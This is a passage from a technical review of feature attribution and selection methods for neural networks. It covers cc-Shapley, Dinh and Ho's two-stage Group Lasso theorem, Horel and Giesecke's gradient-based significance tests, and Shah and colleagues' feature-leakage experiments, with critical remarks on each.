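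Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley value changes how the other features enter the calculation. The usual formula compares predictions given the observed glucose level, whereas cc-Shapley uses what would happen if someone set the glucose level by intervention. Setting it removes the link between breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Feature 2 in the suppressor example also gets zero, if it causes the disturbance in feature 1. The method still detects the combination when the label is the product of two features with values of 1 and −1, giving each feature half of the label's value.

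The analyst has to know which variables cause which, and nobody has a causal diagram for the pixels of an ordinary image. The method also assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the others. The photograph violates this assumption, because the lighting affects the brightness of both the object and the wall.

Specially collected data can supply some of the missing knowledge. Joshi and colleagues note that no method can recover hidden causes from unlabelled data without additional structure. They describe a method for language models that gets this structure from pairs of examples in which some concepts have changed. In the photograph example, two pictures of the same object under different lighting would differ by the same amount in both features. A researcher could see from such pairs that an equal change in the brightness of both features does not affect the label.

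### Feature selection during training

There are at least two ways to define a relevant feature of the data. It can be one that is associated with the label by itself, or one that the best predictor depends on.

| Feature | Associated with the label by itself | Best predictor depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| d, if the label is s and the other feature is s + d | No | Yes |
| x₁, if the label is x₁x₂ and both are 1 or −1 at random | No | Yes |
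| A noisy copy of a feature that determines the label | Yes | No |

The main positive results for neural networks use the best predictor, so they count a suppressor as a correct discovery.

Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a two-stage training procedure can select exactly the right features as the training set grows. Let w_k be the list of weights that connect feature k to the first layer. The first stage minimises the mean squared error plus λₙΣ‖w_k‖, a penalty called the Group Lasso, which can set all the weights of a feature to zero together. The second stage trains again with the penalty

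$$\zeta_n\sum_k\frac{\|w_k\|}{\|\hat w_k\|^{\gamma}},$$

where ŵ_k comes from the first stage and γ is a positive constant. A feature with small weights after the first stage gets a large penalty in the second, while the penalty on a relevant feature stays moderate.

According to the theorem, with probability approaching 1, the second stage keeps some non-zero weights for every relevant feature and sets all the weights of every other feature to zero. This requires λₙ to shrink like n^(−1/4) and ζₙ not to shrink too fast. The printed theorem gives only this lower limit for ζₙ, but the proof also requires ζₙ to go to zero. A large constant ζₙ would satisfy the printed condition and could remove every feature.

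Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, for example after two units in a layer swap places, so the weights are not identifiable. Dinh and Ho therefore consider all the settings that compute the true function. In each of them, the weights of a relevant feature are larger than some fixed positive size, and replacing the weights of an irrelevant feature with zeros leaves the function unchanged. An inequality for analytic functions then shows that if a network has nearly the smallest possible error, its weights must be close to one of these settings.

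The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The labels are the output of a network of the chosen architecture plus random noise.
- The network has a fixed size and bounded weights, and its activation functions are analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near every point. This allows the hyperbolic tangent but excludes ReLU units.
- The features have a positive, continuous density on their domain, so no feature is an exact function of the others.
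- Training finds the global minimum of the penalised error.

The theorem allows convolutional networks, but images violate its assumption about the density. In MNIST the corner pixels are always black, so we cannot learn from the data how the label would depend on them. Unlike the irrepresentable condition for the lasso, the theorem does allow features to be strongly, but not perfectly, correlated.

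Dinh and Ho tested the two-stage procedure on 100 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 examples and 50 features, 10 of them relevant. The network had three hidden layers of 20 units. The procedure selected exactly the right features in 63 of the 100 runs, and the Group Lasso alone never did. The Group Lasso almost always kept the relevant features but failed to remove others, whereas the two-stage procedure sometimes removed relevant ones. Its 37% error rate is substantial given that the data came from a network of the assumed kind, so the asymptotic result may be a poor guide at this sample size.

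On 506 records of Boston house prices, the Group Lasso kept all 13 features and the two-stage procedure kept 11, but nobody knows which of the 13 matter. When Dinh and Ho added 13 features of pure noise, the Group Lasso had trouble telling them from the original ones.

### Significance tests based on gradients

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, test one feature at a time without retraining the network. Let f₀(x) be the average label for inputs with features x. Their null hypothesis is that

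$$\lambda_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_0(X)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]=0,$$

which means that f₀ does not change with feature j anywhere in the data. The test statistic replaces f₀ by the trained network and averages its squared gradient over the training examples. It is therefore an average of squared gradient saliency maps, one for each example. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling.

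Their theorem gives the limiting distribution, under the null hypothesis, of the statistic multiplied by a factor that grows with n. It covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, where the number of units grows with the sample size at a limited rate. The features must have a bounded, positive density, and f₀ must be smooth, with the size of its derivatives below a constant B. The proof also assumes a technical condition on how well training maximises the fit.

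The limiting distribution scales with B², and B is unknown in practice. Horel and Giesecke estimate it by adding pure-noise features to the data, refitting the network, and measuring the statistic for those features. Their formula for the limit does not contain the noise level of the labels, which is surprising because one would expect noisier labels to produce larger spurious gradients.

They simulated labels from eight independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

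$$Y=8+X_1^2+X_2X_3+\cos X_4+e^{X_5X_6}+0.1X_7+\varepsilon.$$

X₈ has no effect, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of only 0.01. With 100,000 training examples, the statistic was 1.31 for X₁ (true value 1.33), 0.0101 for X₇ (true value 0.01), and 0.0000042 for X₈.

| Share of 250 datasets in which the test rejected at the 5% level | X₁ to X₆ | X₇ | X₈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient test, limit computed from a series | 100% | 100% | 35% |
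| Gradient test, limit computed from random networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| t-test in a linear regression | 5–10% | 100% | 4% |

The linear regression misses every feature whose effect is not linear. The gradient test finds them all, but its rate of false positives depends heavily on how the analyst approximates the limiting distribution. Horel and Giesecke call the results in the second row perfect, but a test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time. A rate of 0% means that the threshold is too high. This does no harm when the labels have so little noise, but it could hide weak effects in noisier data. When Horel and Giesecke made some of the features correlated, the second version still found all seven relevant features and wrongly rejected the null hypothesis for X₈ in 0.4% of datasets.

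Horel and Giesecke also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, and found 64 of 68 features significant. The last sale price, plot size and month of sale ranked highest. With that much data, even very small effects can be significant.

A significant result also doesn't show that the feature matters for a particular input, because it may matter only for others. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) extends significance testing to subgroups and single inputs. For a single input, it tests the gradient at that point, which can be zero even for a relevant feature.

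### Gradients of networks trained in the usual way

These guarantees require special penalties or small networks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, asked whether the gradients of ordinary image classifiers mark the pixels that carry information about the label. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one with only the top k% of pixels in every image and the other with only the bottom k%. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% network's accuracy from the top-k% network's. The difference, which they call DiffROAR, should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels.

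Because ROAR retrains the network, it is a poor test of whether a saliency map describes a fixed network. It is better suited to testing whether the map identifies features that matter in the data, since that depends on what any network could learn from the pixels.

For fully connected networks with two hidden layers, the difference was positive on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but on Fashion MNIST the gradients did no better than a random ranking. For two deeper convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. As in ROAR, though, the positions of the kept pixels may also reveal the label.

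Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which features determined the label. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information about it. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and almost none of their predictions changed when the researchers blanked out the uninformative block. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

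Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. The gradient is still accurate about the network, which has learned to detect digits in the uninformative block, so adding strokes of a digit there could well change the output. The mistake is to read the map as showing where the information is in this image.

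For example, suppose each input has ten numbers, where one of the first five equals the label (1 or −1) and the rest are zero. The sum of the first five numbers always equals the label, and its gradient is 1 for all five, including the four that are zero in a given input. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width. Among the classifiers that separate the two classes by the widest margin, at least one has gradients of equal size everywhere the signal can appear and zero gradients elsewhere. Earlier work shows that training, if it converges, leads to a classifier with the widest margin, but Shah and colleagues do not prove that training picks this one.

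The choice of estimand is part of the problem. For the sum of five numbers, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives a non-zero score only to the number that carries the label. But in the earlier example it gave all the credit to the suppressor, so switching to it does not solve the general problem.

Adversarial training helped in all of these experiments. DiffROAR became positive on all four datasets, and on BlockMNIST the gradients marked only the digit. But later results from Bhusal and colleagues suggest that its effect on gradient maps varies between datasets. Adversarial training also produces a different network, so it can help a scientist who is free to choose her model, but it can't help an auditor explain an existing one.

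Adversarial training also does not necessarily remove suppressors. The function x₁ − x₂ labels every input correctly even if an adversary changes each feature by any amount less than 0.5, so training against such small changes does not push the model to stop using feature 2.
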